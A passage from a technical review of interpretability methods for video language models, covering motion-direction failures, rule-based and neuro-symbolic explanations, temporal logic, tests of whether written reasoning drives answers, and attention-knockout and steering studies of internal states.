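In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested VideoLLMs on videos where neither the scene nor the object gives a clue to the direction of motion. A single shape moves left, right, up or down across a plain background, and the model chooses the direction from four options in random order. LLaVA-Video-7B was right 27.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The researchers call this failure directional motion blindness.

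The model had the information. A linear probe could read the direction from the vision encoder with 99.8% accuracy, and from the internal state that produces the answer with about 95%. Kim and colleagues found similar results for speed. Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step about locations, or that added a coordinate grid, raised its accuracy to at most 34.7%.

Other models did better on the same videos. GPT-4o scored 46.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 69.5%. If the four directions are equally common, a model that can distinguish horizontal from vertical movement, but not left from right or up from down, should score about 50%. The best models must therefore be able to distinguish opposite directions at least some of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the only closed models in the comparison, and newer ones have since replaced both, so the results don't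 show how current closed models would do.

Training data is a likely cause. Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video-178K, a dataset for training VideoLLMs, depend on direction. They then trained LLaVA-Video-7B further on 100,000 synthetic videos of moving shapes, with questions about direction, colour and shape:

| Training | Shapes on plain backgrounds | Cut-out objects on real backgrounds | Real videos |
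|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6% | 25.8% | 43.1% |
| With synthetic videos | 99.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% |
| With synthetic videos and motion prediction | 99.6% | 72.5% | 64.5% |

For the last row, the model also had to predict the direction of movement from the change in its features between neighbouring frames. Guessing would give 39.7% on the real videos. The additional training clearly helps, but this doesn't prove that a shortage of such examples caused the original failure, since extra training can also make up for a weakness in the model's design.

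The shape is the only thing in the video, so a heat map would probably highlight it whether or not the model detected its direction of motion. Running the model again on the reversed video is a more direct test.

### Tracing a decision to training clips

The studies of shortcuts link errors to patterns in the training data. Linking one decision to particular clips requires knowing how the decision would have changed without them. The direct method is to remove a clip, retrain the model and compare the scores. Doing this for every clip in a dataset the size of Something-Something v2 would take well over 100,000 training runs.

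Influence functions, which Hiley and colleagues considered a natural fit for video, estimate the result without retraining. If n is the number of training clips, removing clip z changes the score f of a test clip x by approximately

(1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) shows how the error on clip z changes with the model's weights, ∇f(x) shows how the score for x changes with them, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Suppose a model has a single weight and 100 training clips, with ∇L(z) = −4, ∇f(x) = 5 and H = 2. The estimated change in the score from removing clip z is (1/100) · 5 · ½ · (−4) = −0.1, so clip z had raised the score by 0.1. For a model with 100 million weights, H has 10¹⁶ entries, so further approximation is unavoidable. The formula also assumes that training ended at a stable minimum, which is doubtful for large networks.

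Another obstacle is that the method requires the weights and the training clips, including those used to train the encoder, and companies rarely release all of these. Near-duplicate clips also cause the same problem as near-duplicate frames. If 500 training clips show someone closing a drawer, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, even if together they explain why the model answered "closing". Scoring groups of similar clips would make more sense.

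Researchers need to check any such estimate. They could remove the highest-ranked clips, retrain the model, and compare it with one retrained after removing the same number of clips at random. They would have to repeat this several times, because two training runs on the same data can give different models. Replacing the highest-ranked clips with restyled or reversed copies and retraining could also show whether the clips' look or movement mattered.

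None of the studies discussed here reports a test of this kind for a video classifier, though someone may have made one work. Ahn and colleagues come closest. They controlled which verbs and objects occurred together in training, then measured the effect on verb predictions. Their experiment provides good evidence about the training set as a whole, but it doesn't identify which clips influenced any single prediction.

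## Explaining a decision by changes in the scene and by steps of reasoning

Heat maps, frame sets and influential training clips leave the viewer to work out what happened in the video. An explanation can instead list what changed in the scene. A scene state is a list of the objects present at one moment, their attributes (the microwave is closed) and the relationships between them (the hand is holding the cloth). It describes the scene, not the model's internal activations. An action is a rule that compares two successive states. For example, "opening" means that something is closed in one state and open in the next.

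If a system computes its label by applying such rules, the explanation is built in, because the change it reports is the reason for the label.

### Actions as changes of state

Zhuo, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Video Action Reasoning via Prior Knowledge and State Transitions*, built a system of this kind for household videos. It has four steps:

1. **Locate the objects.** People mark the objects by hand in a few frames, and a tracking algorithm follows them through the rest of the video.
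2. **Recognise the states.** In each frame, one network classifies the attributes of every object and another classifies the relationships between pairs. Both also receive the object categories, since an open bottle looks nothing like an open microwave. The result is a scene graph for that frame.
3. **Link the graphs.** The tracks connect each object across frames, which gives one graph for the whole video. A sliding window of five frames removes states that appear only briefly.
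4. **Apply the rules.** When an attribute or relationship changes, the system looks up the action that this change defines.

In one video, the microwave goes from closed to open at frame 216, and the system reports "open". At frame 242, a hand goes from not holding a cloth to holding it, and the system reports "pick". Each report includes the objects, their positions and the frame of the change. The system treats every change separately, so it can also report simultaneous actions, such as a man putting down a cup with one hand while picking up an apple with the other.

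These are some of the rules:

| Action | Change | Between |
|---|---|---|
| open | closed → open | (a single object: medicine box, microwave or bottle) |
| pick | not holding → holding | hand and any of ten objects |
| drink | apart → contacting | head and cup or bottle |
| microwave food | separate → containing | microwave and cup, box or bowl |
| clean | separate → containing | microwave and cloth |

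Anyone can read this table and find faults in its rules. For example, they would label pressing a cold bottle to the forehead as drinking, and heating a damp cloth in the microwave as cleaning. A network trained on the same videos might rely on equally crude cues, but finding them would take many experiments.

Zhuo and colleagues tested the system on CAD-120, a collection of daily activities, which they re-annotated and divided into 551 clips with ten labels, including one for "nothing happened". The system recognized states with 94% accuracy overall, but only 74% for "open". Its average recall for actions (the share of actions present that it found) was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for TSN, a two-stream network trained on the clips.

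That comparison favours the rule system, partly because the overall figures give each action equal weight. Weighting the actions by their number of clips would put the two systems about level, at roughly 0.82 and 0.83. The rule system can also report several actions per clip, while TSN gives one label, and extra reports do not lower recall. The rule system's average precision was 0.52, so about half of what it reported was wrong. Such errors are to be expected, because the clips average 59 frames and any object or pair can change state by mistake in each frame.

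### A program for each question

Rules over observed changes can't answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) tests this with 20,000 synthetic five-second videos in which simple objects, such as a rubber sphere or a metal cube, collide on a table top. Its more than 300,000 questions cover what the video shows, what was responsible for an event, what will happen next, and what would happen if an object were missing.

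Their own model, Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning (NS-DR), combines neural networks with an ordinary computer program:

- The *video parser* is an object detector that lists the objects in each frame with their colour, material, shape and position.
- The *dynamics predictor* represents the objects as nodes in a graph and their relations as links. It is a neural network that predicts how the objects move and when they collide.
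- The *question parser* is a recurrent network that translates the question into a program made of fixed modules.
- The *program executor* runs these modules, which are written in Python, on the lists of objects and events.

One counterfactual question is "Which event will happen if the rubber sphere is removed?", and one of its options is "The cube collides with the metal sphere". To judge this option, the executor filters the list of objects for rubber and then for spheres, which leaves one object. The module Get_counterfact deletes this object's node and all its links, and the dynamics predictor works out how the remaining objects move, which produces a new list of events. The option's own short program picks out the collision between the cube and the metal sphere. The module Belong_to then returns yes if that collision is on the new list and no otherwise.

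If the answer is wrong, a person can find the step that failed. The program may have removed the wrong object, or the predicted path of the cube may be implausible. The trace does not show why the dynamics predictor produced that path, because the predictor is a neural network.

The accuracies below are for complete questions. A multiple-choice question counts as correct only if the model judges every option correctly.

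| Question type | NS-DR | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Explanatory | 79.6% | 23.7% |
| Predictive | 68.7% | 48.9% |
| Counterfactual | 42.2% | 25.1% |

None of the other models had a component for predicting motion. Yi and colleagues attribute the low counterfactual score to errors that build up over long predictions. They also acknowledge that NS-DR needs unusual training data, including 4,000 frames with objects outlined and labelled, and 1,000 questions paired with their programs, which would be hard to obtain for real videos.

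The programs also show how the dataset defines a cause. In an explanatory question, one event counts as responsible for another if it comes earlier in a chain of events linked by shared objects. If a sphere hits a cube and then a cylinder, the first collision counts as responsible for the second, even if the sphere would have hit the cylinder anyway. Only the counterfactual questions are about what would have happened without an object. A user who reads "responsible for" in the everyday sense could therefore misunderstand a correct answer.

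### Temporal logic on real video

Real videos contain far more kinds of objects and events than CLEVRER, so recent systems use a vision-language model to fill in the states. The formal part is often temporal logic, which combines statements with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

For the bottle clip, the formula "(bottle not moving) until (hand touching bottle)" rules out a bottle that slid by itself until a hand stopped it, which the concept list could not do. The formula holds because the bottle does not move in frames 1 to 4 and the hand first touches it in frame 5. If the bottle slid before the hand touched it, the formula would fail at the first frame of movement.

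*NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to questions about long videos. One example question is which topping a woman adds to her bowl after pouring hot water over granola and spooning in yogurt. A language model turns the question into statements and a formula. A vision-language model then estimates the probability of each statement in each short window of frames. The system uses these estimates to build an automaton, a graph whose states are the windows and whose links lead from one window to the next. A model checker, a program that tests automata against formulas, calculates the probability that the video satisfies the formula, and the system selects the matching segment. It extends the segment to include what happened just before or after, and gives it to a VideoLLM, which answers the question.

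On a subset of LongVideoBench, a set of questions about long videos, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 50.4% to 60.1%, which corresponds to 22 more correct answers out of 228. Two other models each gained 13 correct answers. The logic may not account for the whole gain, because the model received 32 frames either way, and 32 frames from a short segment show more detail than 32 from the whole video. A control with segments of the same length, chosen without a formula, would separate the two effects.

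The formula explains only the choice of segment. It can show that the system selected the part after the yogurt, but a VideoLLM then identifies the topping, and its decision is as opaque as before.

The formula can also fail to match the question. In temporal logic, a plain "and" applies to a single moment. The published formula for the granola question joins "pours" and "spoons" with a plain "and", so under the standard definitions both must happen at once, although the paper's illustration places them at frames 1 and 21. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about a man who finds tree branches, strips their bark and then uses them, with the formula "(eventually finds and eventually debarks) until uses". Read literally, this formula rejects a video in which the man does these things once each in that order, because it requires the finding to still lie ahead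 at every moment before the use. A formula that fits the question is "eventually (finds, and eventually (debarks, and eventually uses))". The software may apply the formulas more loosely, but the reliability of a formal check still depends on how accurately the question is translated.

*RT-NeuS* mainly addresses speed. Liang and colleagues report that the earlier pipeline can take almost 130 times as long as prompting a VideoLLM, and they cut this time by a factor of up to 13. Most of the saving comes from using a lightweight image-text model to discard frames that don't resemble any of the statements before the main check. The system then marks every statement as false in the discarded frames. Liang and colleagues note that it can't recover evidence lost in this way. "The man never puts down the axe" could therefore pass the check if the frame in which he puts it down was discarded.

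*Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026) applies the logic during training. Its system, VSeek, turns questions into formal specifications and uses them to calculate rewards while the model learns to search a video. This may well produce better searches, but a specification used only in training is not a step in any later decision, so it can't explain one the way an executed program can.

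### What a formal guarantee would cover

The systems above check a description of the video. *A SAT-centered XAI method for Deep Learning based Video Understanding* (Key, 2025) proposes checking the video model itself with a SAT solver. Given a set of logical conditions on true-or-false variables, a SAT solver either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist.

The proposal is to round every weight, activation and video feature to a fixed number of bits and write the whole network as logical conditions on those bits. The explanation for a label would be a minimal set of features that guarantees the label, whatever values the other features take. This is much stronger than the sufficient frame sets described earlier, which preserve a label when one particular kind of filler replaces the other frames.

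The guarantee would apply only to the rounded network, which may not always give the same label as the original. The method would also start from features that a separate step extracts from the frames, so the explanation might consist of a few numbers that a viewer can't interpret. Key only sketches the arguments that the method is correct and complete, and says full proofs might involve bounding the rounding error.

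The published algorithm has a more basic fault. It starts with all features fixed, releases them one at a time, and after each step uses the solver to check whether the predicted label is still *possible*. But releasing a feature only removes a restriction, so a label that was possible stays possible. The algorithm will therefore release every feature and return an empty explanation.

Key's own example of a neuron shows the problem. The neuron outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so when it outputs 1, the correct explanation is the pair of inputs. The algorithm releases the first input, finds that an output of 1 is still possible, and drops that input from the explanation. It then does the same with the second. It should instead test whether any other output is possible. With only the second input fixed at 1, the output could be 0, so the first input has to stay.

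This is easy to correct, and doing so would make the algorithm match the definition Key gives earlier in the paper. Scaling is a harder problem because the number of conditions grows rapidly with the size of the network and the video, and Key expects this to be a serious obstacle. The paper reports no experiments and leaves evaluation on real videos to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the method can explain even a small video model.

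### Valid rules and wrong states

The main weakness of explanations by scene states is that people can read the rules but can't see how the network recognizes the states. In one of Zhuo and colleagues' failure cases, a girl stands in front of a closed microwave and the attribute network classifies it as open. From this wrong state, the rule correctly derives the action "open". If the network returns to "closed" when she steps aside, the system will also report "close". Both explanations would name an object, a frame and a change of state, and they would be consistent with each other, but neither action took place. Smoothing over five frames can't remove the error if she stands there for two seconds.

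In another case, a hand is so close to a bowl that the relationship network classifies it as holding the bowl. To learn why, someone would have to examine that network with the methods used for any other image classifier, such as heat maps. The same is true of the vision-language model that scores the statements in NeuS-QA.

False detections are easy to check because the explanation gives the frame number. For example, anyone can look at frame 216 and see whether the microwave is open. Missed detections are harder to find because they have no entry in the timeline. Finding them requires watching the whole video, which the system was meant to make unnecessary.

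Written reasoning can fail in the same way. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) examined wrong answers by VideoLLMs and found that many of the reasoning texts had no errors in logic but started from visual details that were not in the video, or from isolated fragments of it.

### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A VideoLLM's reasoning may resemble an NS-DR trace, but the model's answer doesn't have to depend on that reasoning. If someone changes "rubber" to "metal" in an NS-DR program, the executor will remove a different sphere and work out the answer again. A VideoLLM can base its answer on the reasoning text, but also directly on the video and the question, so it might give the same answer whatever the text contained.

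*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) states a test of whether an answer depends on its justification. If someone alters the justification, the answer should change accordingly. The paper also cites research suggesting that language models often determine an answer first and then generate reasoning to fit it. For video, both the link from the video to the text and the link from the text to the answer need testing.

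Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026), in *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, mainly tested the first link. They asked two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL multiple-choice questions from Video-MME, a general benchmark, and told the models to write at least five numbered steps, each citing a frame, before answering. They then replaced the video with a different one from the same type of task. In one example, they replaced a video of two people in Spider-Man costumes drinking tea with one of a baseball match. The model described the match and replied that none of the options applied.

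Over the whole test, the original and new reasoning shared few words (an overlap of 0.14 for the 32B model and 0.12 for the 7B model, where 1 means identical vocabulary). The answer changed in 67.2% of cases for the 32B model and 59.9% for the 7B model. The models use no randomness when generating text, so the changes must come from the video.

Fan and colleagues also damaged the original videos in several ways:

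| Video | 32B: correct | 32B: answer changed | 7B: correct | 7B: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | – | 60.4% | – |
| Frames shuffled | 57.3% | 37.5% | 58.3% | 26.4% |
| Middle frame repeated | 45.8% | 54.2% | 43.1% | 52.8% |
| All black | 40.6% | 60.4% | 36.8% | 61.8% |

Shuffling hardly affects accuracy, but it changes more than a third of the larger model's answers. The 67.2% for a replaced video is less impressive by comparison, because many answers were already unstable. When every frame was black, the models still did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, so the wording of many questions reveals part of the answer.

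These results show that the text and the answer both depend on the video, but not that the answer depends on the text, since the model could derive each from the video separately. The 7B model was right 59.1% of the time when prompted to answer directly and 53.3% when prompted to reason first. When it had to answer before writing its reasoning, so that the text could not affect the answer, it lost less than one point compared with answering directly. This suggests that the text does influence the answer, in this case for the worse. Fan and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, that an early mistake carries over into the final choice.

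However, the evidence is weak. Under a stricter rule for recognising answers, the loss was 7.3 points with reasoning first and 3.8 points with the answer first. For the 32B model, the effect of reasoning changed sign depending on how the researchers treated answers in the wrong format.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, tested whether models use the evidence they cite in their reasoning. They trained models with two to three billion weights to write each reasoning step as a small question and answer, with a time span and a box in the frame. They then blacked out the cited boxes, reran the models and counted how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size at random positions in the same frames.

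| Removed | Dataset | Correct answers lost | Lost in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes | CLEVRER | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Cited boxes | NExT-QA | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Cited objects, in all frames | NExT-QA | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On NExT-QA, a set of real videos with questions about causes and the order of events, removing the cited boxes made almost no difference. Yet about 60% of the boxes matched the location an object detector found for the named object, compared with less than 20% of random boxes. A reader who checked the citations would often find the right object in the right place, and could easily conclude that the answer depended on it.

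Near-duplicate frames are part of the reason. The models typically cited an object in two frames, but it was visible in 14 of the 16. Removing it from every frame had a much larger effect, so the answers depended on the objects to some extent. When the researchers hid a cited box, the model usually cited another box in the same frame, which suggests that it found similar evidence elsewhere. The training examples are another likely reason. A larger model wrote them after seeing the correct answer, and 92 of the 100 that the researchers inspected only located and described objects, without reasoning about causes.

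Even the clear result on CLEVRER doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answers, because models that wrote no reasoning also lost more correct answers when the researchers hid the relevant objects than when they hid random areas. Writing reasoning also lowered accuracy. A model trained on both datasets judged 73.9% of CLEVRER items correctly with reasoning, while one trained on the same questions with only the answers judged 90.6% correctly.

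Neither experiment edits the reasoning text, which would test the second link directly. The closest example is a study of audio models, *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), which cut the reasoning of two models short, inserted mistakes, or replaced parts of it with meaningless filler. These edits changed the answers considerably more often than paraphrasing, which left nearly all of them the same. The answers of these two models therefore depended on the content of the reasoning text. Whether this also holds for video models is an open question.

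Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tried to create the link during training. They corrupted one step of the reasoning in half of the examples and penalised the model if it still gave the correct answer a high probability. They did not train a version without this penalty, so its effect is unknown. The penalty applied only to the wording of a step, not to its box, which may be another reason the boxes mattered so little.

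The same kind of edit would work on the bottle clip. Someone could change the written step "the bottle slides left" to "the bottle slides right", leave the video as it is, and let the model continue. If the answer is still "pushing something from right to left", that step did not determine it. If the answer switches to "left to right", it follows the edited text even though the text contradicts the video. The reasoning would then be a faithful account of how the model got from the text to the answer, but not evidence that the model had detected which way the bottle moved.

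## Following information through a model's internal states

Researchers can look at a VideoLLM's internal states, instead of its text, to find out whether it detected which way the bottle moved. An internal state is what the model has computed at some point between receiving the clip and producing an answer.

In a recurrent network, the state is a hidden vector updated after each frame, so the sequence of states follows the order of the frames. A transformer takes in all the frames together, and its state is one vector per token at each layer. One of the VideoLLMs below takes 8 frames of 144 tokens each, so after each of its 32 layers it has 1,152 vectors for the video, plus one for every text token. The steps of a stateful explanation of a transformer are therefore layers, and every frame is present at every step.

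The order of the tokens also matters because most VideoLLMs use causal attention, which means a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Frame 8 can take in information from frame 1, but not the other way round. The video usually comes first, then the question, and the model produces its answer from the last token.

### Early work on recurrent networks

*Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (Bargal, Zunino et al., 2017) traces a label or caption back through a recurrent network in a single backward pass. The method starts at the output and divides the credit at each unit among the inputs that raised its activation. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get three quarters and one quarter of the credit. Repeating this through the layers and time steps produces a heat map over the frames. In a video that contains both cliff diving and horse riding, the map for "cliff diving" highlights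 the evidence for the dive. The credit passes through the hidden states, but the result is a data explanation because it doesn't show what the hidden vector contained after any frame.

*Interpreting video features* (Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues, 2020) compared a 3D convolutional network with a convolutional LSTM by learning a mask over time that finds the part of the clip most important to the decision. The 3D network relied on shorter events and on fewer, connected areas of the picture. This fits the two designs, since the LSTM's hidden vector can carry evidence across a whole clip, while a 3D network's kernel covers only a few frames at once. But a mask over the input can't confirm that the designs caused the difference.

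### Blocking, reading and changing states

Work on VideoLLMs uses more direct tools. Attention knockout blocks attention from one set of tokens to another. Suppose the last token draws on frame 1, frame 2 and the question with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Blocking frame 1 sets its weight to zero, and the other two grow to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they still add up to 1. The rest of the model runs as usual, and the researcher measures how the probability of the answer changes:

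change = (p_blocked − p_original) / p_original

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a change of −25%. Some studies report the plain difference instead, which here is 20 percentage points.

Layer-wise reading, or the logit lens, shows which word an intermediate state most resembles. A language model normally converts only the vectors of its final layer into word probabilities. The lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. For a token on the bottle, the top word might be a meaningless fragment at layer 5 and "bottle" at layer 22. Unlike a linear probe, this needs no new classifier, but it can find only information that already resembles the model's code for a word. (Sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts, do not have this limit.)

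Activation swapping copies vectors from one run of the model into another. Suppose the probability of "right to left" is 0.9 for the bottle clip and 0.1 for the same clip reversed. A researcher runs the original clip, replaces the vector for the word "bottle" at layer 14 with the one from the reversed run, and lets the model continue. If the probability falls to 0.3, the swap produced 0.6 of the 0.8 difference, or 75%. Steering is similar, but adds a vector calculated from many examples.

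### From the frames to the question to the answer

*Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) uses attention knockout to find where in a VideoLLM the frames exchange information. (This is a different team from the one behind *V-JEPA-LM*.) The researchers trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model, on 874,000 video examples and tested it on five tasks from TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark designed to make single frames uninformative. They analysed only questions that the model answered correctly, so its accuracy before any blocking is 100%. The table shows how many answers remained correct when they stopped video tokens from attending to earlier frames.

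| Task | Guessing | Blocked in layers 1–16 | Blocked in layers 17–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two opposite actions | 50% | 75.9% | 99.5% |
| Which action came first | 50% | 79.8% | 99.3% |
| Order of two scenes | 50% | 82.0% | 99.2% |
| Direction of a moving object | 25% | 55.2% | 98.3% |
| Number of moving objects | 25% | 39.2% | 98.8% |

The exchange of information between frames matters almost only in the first half of the model. In one example, blocking it there changed the model's answer about a purple sphere's direction from right to left. The same blocking had little effect on the original image model in most tasks, which suggests that video training created the dependence.

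Still, the model kept at least three quarters of its answers in the first three tasks, well above what guessing would achieve. The question tokens could take information from each frame separately throughout, so the model may have compared the frames at those tokens instead.

Kim and colleagues also blocked attention in shorter ranges of layers, and identified those where this lowered the probability of the answer by more than 5% on the task with opposite actions:

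| Model | Between frames | From video to question | From question to last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, video-trained | 6–15 | 6–20 | 16–25 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, video-trained | 6–15 | 6–20 | 16–30 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B, video-trained | 6–15 | 6–20 | 11–30 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 1–15 | 6–20 | 21–28 |

In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) found that information takes much the same route through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They tested the model on TempCompass, a benchmark of questions about direction, speed, order and other changes over time. Blocking attention between frames hurt performance most near layer 10, where it lowered the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 6 points. Blocking the question's access to the frames hurt most around layer 15. In the deeper layers, blocking the last token's access to the question lowered that probability by more than 40 points in two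 of the four question formats, while blocking its access to the frames had almost no effect.

This route is the best-supported finding here because two teams agree on it using different models and benchmarks. Shi and colleagues also ran a simpler test that supports it. When they removed every video token from layers 20 to 28, accuracy on TempCompass changed by at most 0.2 points, and accuracy on NExT-QA stayed at 75.1%. By that depth, the text tokens already held the video information the model still needed.

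Where the information gathers depends on the question. In multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that the last token drew mainly on the words of the correct option. For questions about actions, the video information went directly to that option. For questions about the direction of a moving cube, it went first to the part of the question that names the cube. When there were no options, the information gathered at the last token. In longer answers, it increasingly gathered at verbs the model had already written, so later words depended less directly on the video, which also matters for written reasoning.

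This may explain an apparent conflict with *CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). When Zhang and colleagues blocked the last token's access to the video tokens showing the relevant object, the accuracy of a video-trained LLaVA-NeXT fell by 25 to 30%, depending on the layers. In the other two studies, blocking the last token's access to even the whole video had little effect. But many of *CIRCUITPROBE*'s questions were open-ended, such as "Which object was thrown by the person?", so they had no answer options where the information could gather.

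Kim and colleagues finally tested whether the route is sufficient by keeping only the attention links in the ranges they had identified, which for LLaVA-NeXT-7B was 42% of all links. Accuracy fell from 51.5% to 51.2% on all of TVBench, and from 30.2% to 29.2% on TOMATO, another benchmark of temporal reasoning. TOMATO is the fairer test, since the ranges came from a TVBench task. Keeping a random 42% of links reduced accuracy to 40.1% on TVBench and 23.1% on TOMATO. This is a weak control, because random blocking damages every route at every depth. Keeping the same types of link in the wrong layers would be a stricter comparison.

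### Where the order of frames comes from

A VideoLLM might tell which frame came first from the position codes attached to its tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, these include a code for time. Shi and colleagues ran two tests to separate the effect of these codes from the effect of frame order. When they reversed the time codes and left the frames alone, the probability of the correct answer fell by only 1.1 to 1.8 points. When they reversed the frames but let each one keep its original code, it fell by up to 15.5 points.

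Their explanation is causal attention. In the normal bottle clip, a late frame with the bottle on the left can draw on early frames with the bottle on the right. If the frames arrive in reverse, the early frames draw on the late ones, and the model treats whatever arrives last as the end of the action. Causal attention therefore already encodes the order by limiting which frames can draw on which, and a separate code for order adds little.

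Position codes still matter for the text. Shuffling the question's codes in the first layer lowered scores on multiple-choice questions by 53 points, while shuffling the video's codes there made no real difference.

However, causal attention may not account for the whole effect of reversing the clip. Qwen2.5-VL merges neighbouring frames, so the eight frames in these tests became four before they reached the language model. If the reversal also swapped the two frames within each pair, the encoder's output would have changed too.

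Shi and colleagues also argue that the last frame collects information from the others. When information could reach the question only from the first of the four merged frames, the probability of the correct multiple-choice answer fell by more than 8 points, compared with typically less than 2 when it could come only from the fourth. But the last frame also shows how the action ended, which could be enough to answer some questions. To rule this out, they reversed videos for yes-or-no questions whose correct answer then flips. The probability now fell most when only the last frame was available. This supports their account if the probability still refers to the answer for the original video, because the last frame would then carry evidence for the opposite order. If it refers to the new correct answer, a last frame that collects information should have remained the most useful.

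The last frame does not collect all the information. Restricting the question to the last frame in layers 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points on TempCompass and by 3.2 points on NExT-QA. Another test suggests that the model compares frames with much earlier ones. Accuracy fell by less than 1 point when each token could attend only to the same area in all earlier frames, but it fell further when each token could attend to the whole previous frame and nothing earlier.

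Zhang and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about temporal reasoning. They propose that VideoLLMs mostly describe the state in each frame and add up the evidence, without representing the change itself. They base this partly on a layer-by-layer reading of a clip in which someone stands up. At one token position, words related to sitting persisted into frames where the person had already begun to rise.

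The paper's own reversal test makes a pure frame-by-frame account unlikely. When the frames were reversed on questions the models had answered correctly, Qwen2.5-VL still answered 79.4% correctly and a version of LLaVA-OneVision 54.4%. Reversal keeps every frame, so these models must use order in some way. Some of the lost answers may be right for the reversed clip, since a question about what happened first then has a different answer. The token in the standing-up clip could also hold information about the change in a form that no single word expresses. The lens would then return "sitting" and miss the rest.

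### When objects and actions become readable

Kim et al. and Zhang et al. both applied the logit lens to video tokens, with partly conflicting results. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, Kim et al. counted how often the top word was on a list of spatial words, such as "bag" and "door", or on a list of temporal words, such as "open" and "sit". Spatial words began to appear in very early layers and temporal words in the middle layers. The temporal words were mostly at token positions where spatial words had not already appeared.

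Zhang and colleagues measured how often the top word was correct, using only tokens on the relevant object. In their models, objects and actions were both nearly unreadable in early layers, and readability rose sharply in the middle to late ones. In a 34-billion-parameter model, the rise began around layer 40. The measures differ enough to explain much of the conflict. A normalised count over all video tokens can show spatial words emerging early even when only a few tokens produce them, while the average over an object's tokens stays low until most of those tokens produce the correct word.

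A model may not use all the information that can be read from its internal states, so Zhang and colleagues also removed the object's tokens, replacing them with an uninformative average taken from 10,000 images. For the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, replacing the object tokens (354 on average) reduced accuracy on open questions from 100% to 17.3%, while replacing 900 random tokens reduced it only to 89.3%.

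The large drop in accuracy after removing the object's tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the original video and wrongly with the object masked. That selection almost guarantees a large drop. Their next test is more informative. They inserted the model's code for the object's name, such as "towel", instead of the average, and accuracy rose from 17.3% to 82.9%. The name is most of what the model needs for questions that ask which object someone took or threw. The test can't show whether a name would be enough for questions about movement.

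### Directions that carry time

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for information about time in the vectors of words rather than those of video tokens. The hypothesis is that the model adds a marker to the word for an object to record where or when the object appears, then reasons about the marked word.

To isolate the marker for time, the researchers made eight-frame synthetic videos in which objects appear at different moments. For each object, they took the vector for its word in each video and subtracted the average over all moments, which removes what the vectors share across videos. Averaging the remainders over different objects gives one marker per moment.

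In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, the word "bottle" has the vector (3, 1) when the bottle appears early and (3, 5) when it appears late. The average is (3, 3), so the markers are (0, −2) for early and (0, 2) for late. To steer the model from early to late, a researcher subtracts the first marker and adds the second:

(3, 1) − (0, −2) + (0, 2) = (3, 5)

Kang and colleagues found such markers in LLaVA-Video, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5. The vector for the word "before" lay closer to the markers for early frames, and the vector for "after" lay closer to those for late frames. As expected, steering LLaVA-Video with late markers shifted its answers about real videos towards "after", and early markers shifted them towards "before". Kang and colleagues also reversed videos and swapped the vectors of object words between the original and reversed runs. The swap had the most effect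 in the middle layers, which fits the route from video to question described above, though the results were noisy.

The evidence is more limited for time than for space. For still images, the researchers tried to reverse eleven models' answers about left and right. Steering with the markers changed about 64% of the answers in the median model. Random vectors of the same length changed 29.5%, a high rate for vectors that carry no meaning. The researchers had scaled the markers to five times the length of the original vector, so even a random vector of that length could disrupt the model. For video, they graph the effect of steering but report neither a comparable percentage nor a result for random vectors.

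The markers also record when something appears but not how it moves. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their questions about time depend on appearance. A marker for "late" would not help a model tell a bottle pushed to the left from one pushed to the right.

In all three video models, the markers for the final frame or frames lay far from the others, which recalls the result about the last frame. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because many training questions need only the end of the video. The pattern could also arise because the last frame collects information from the others, and their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

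### Strengthening temporal heads

If a part of the model supports temporal reasoning, making it stronger might improve the answers. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. Zhang and colleagues looked for heads that give enough of their attention to the video and spread it over several frames that lie far apart. They measured the number of frames with

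n = 1 / Σ pₜ²

where pₜ is the share of the head's video attention that goes to frame t. A head that looks at one frame has n = 1, and one that divides its attention equally between two has n = 2. The distance is the standard deviation of the attended positions, with 0 for the first frame and 1 for the last. The published minimum for this is 0.8, but a standard deviation on that scale can't exceed 0.5. The figure may be a percentile, or it may be an error, and anyone who wants to repeat the experiment needs to know which.

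They then multiplied the output of the selected heads by a constant, one range of layers at a time, without retraining. These are accuracies on TempCompass with 16 frames:

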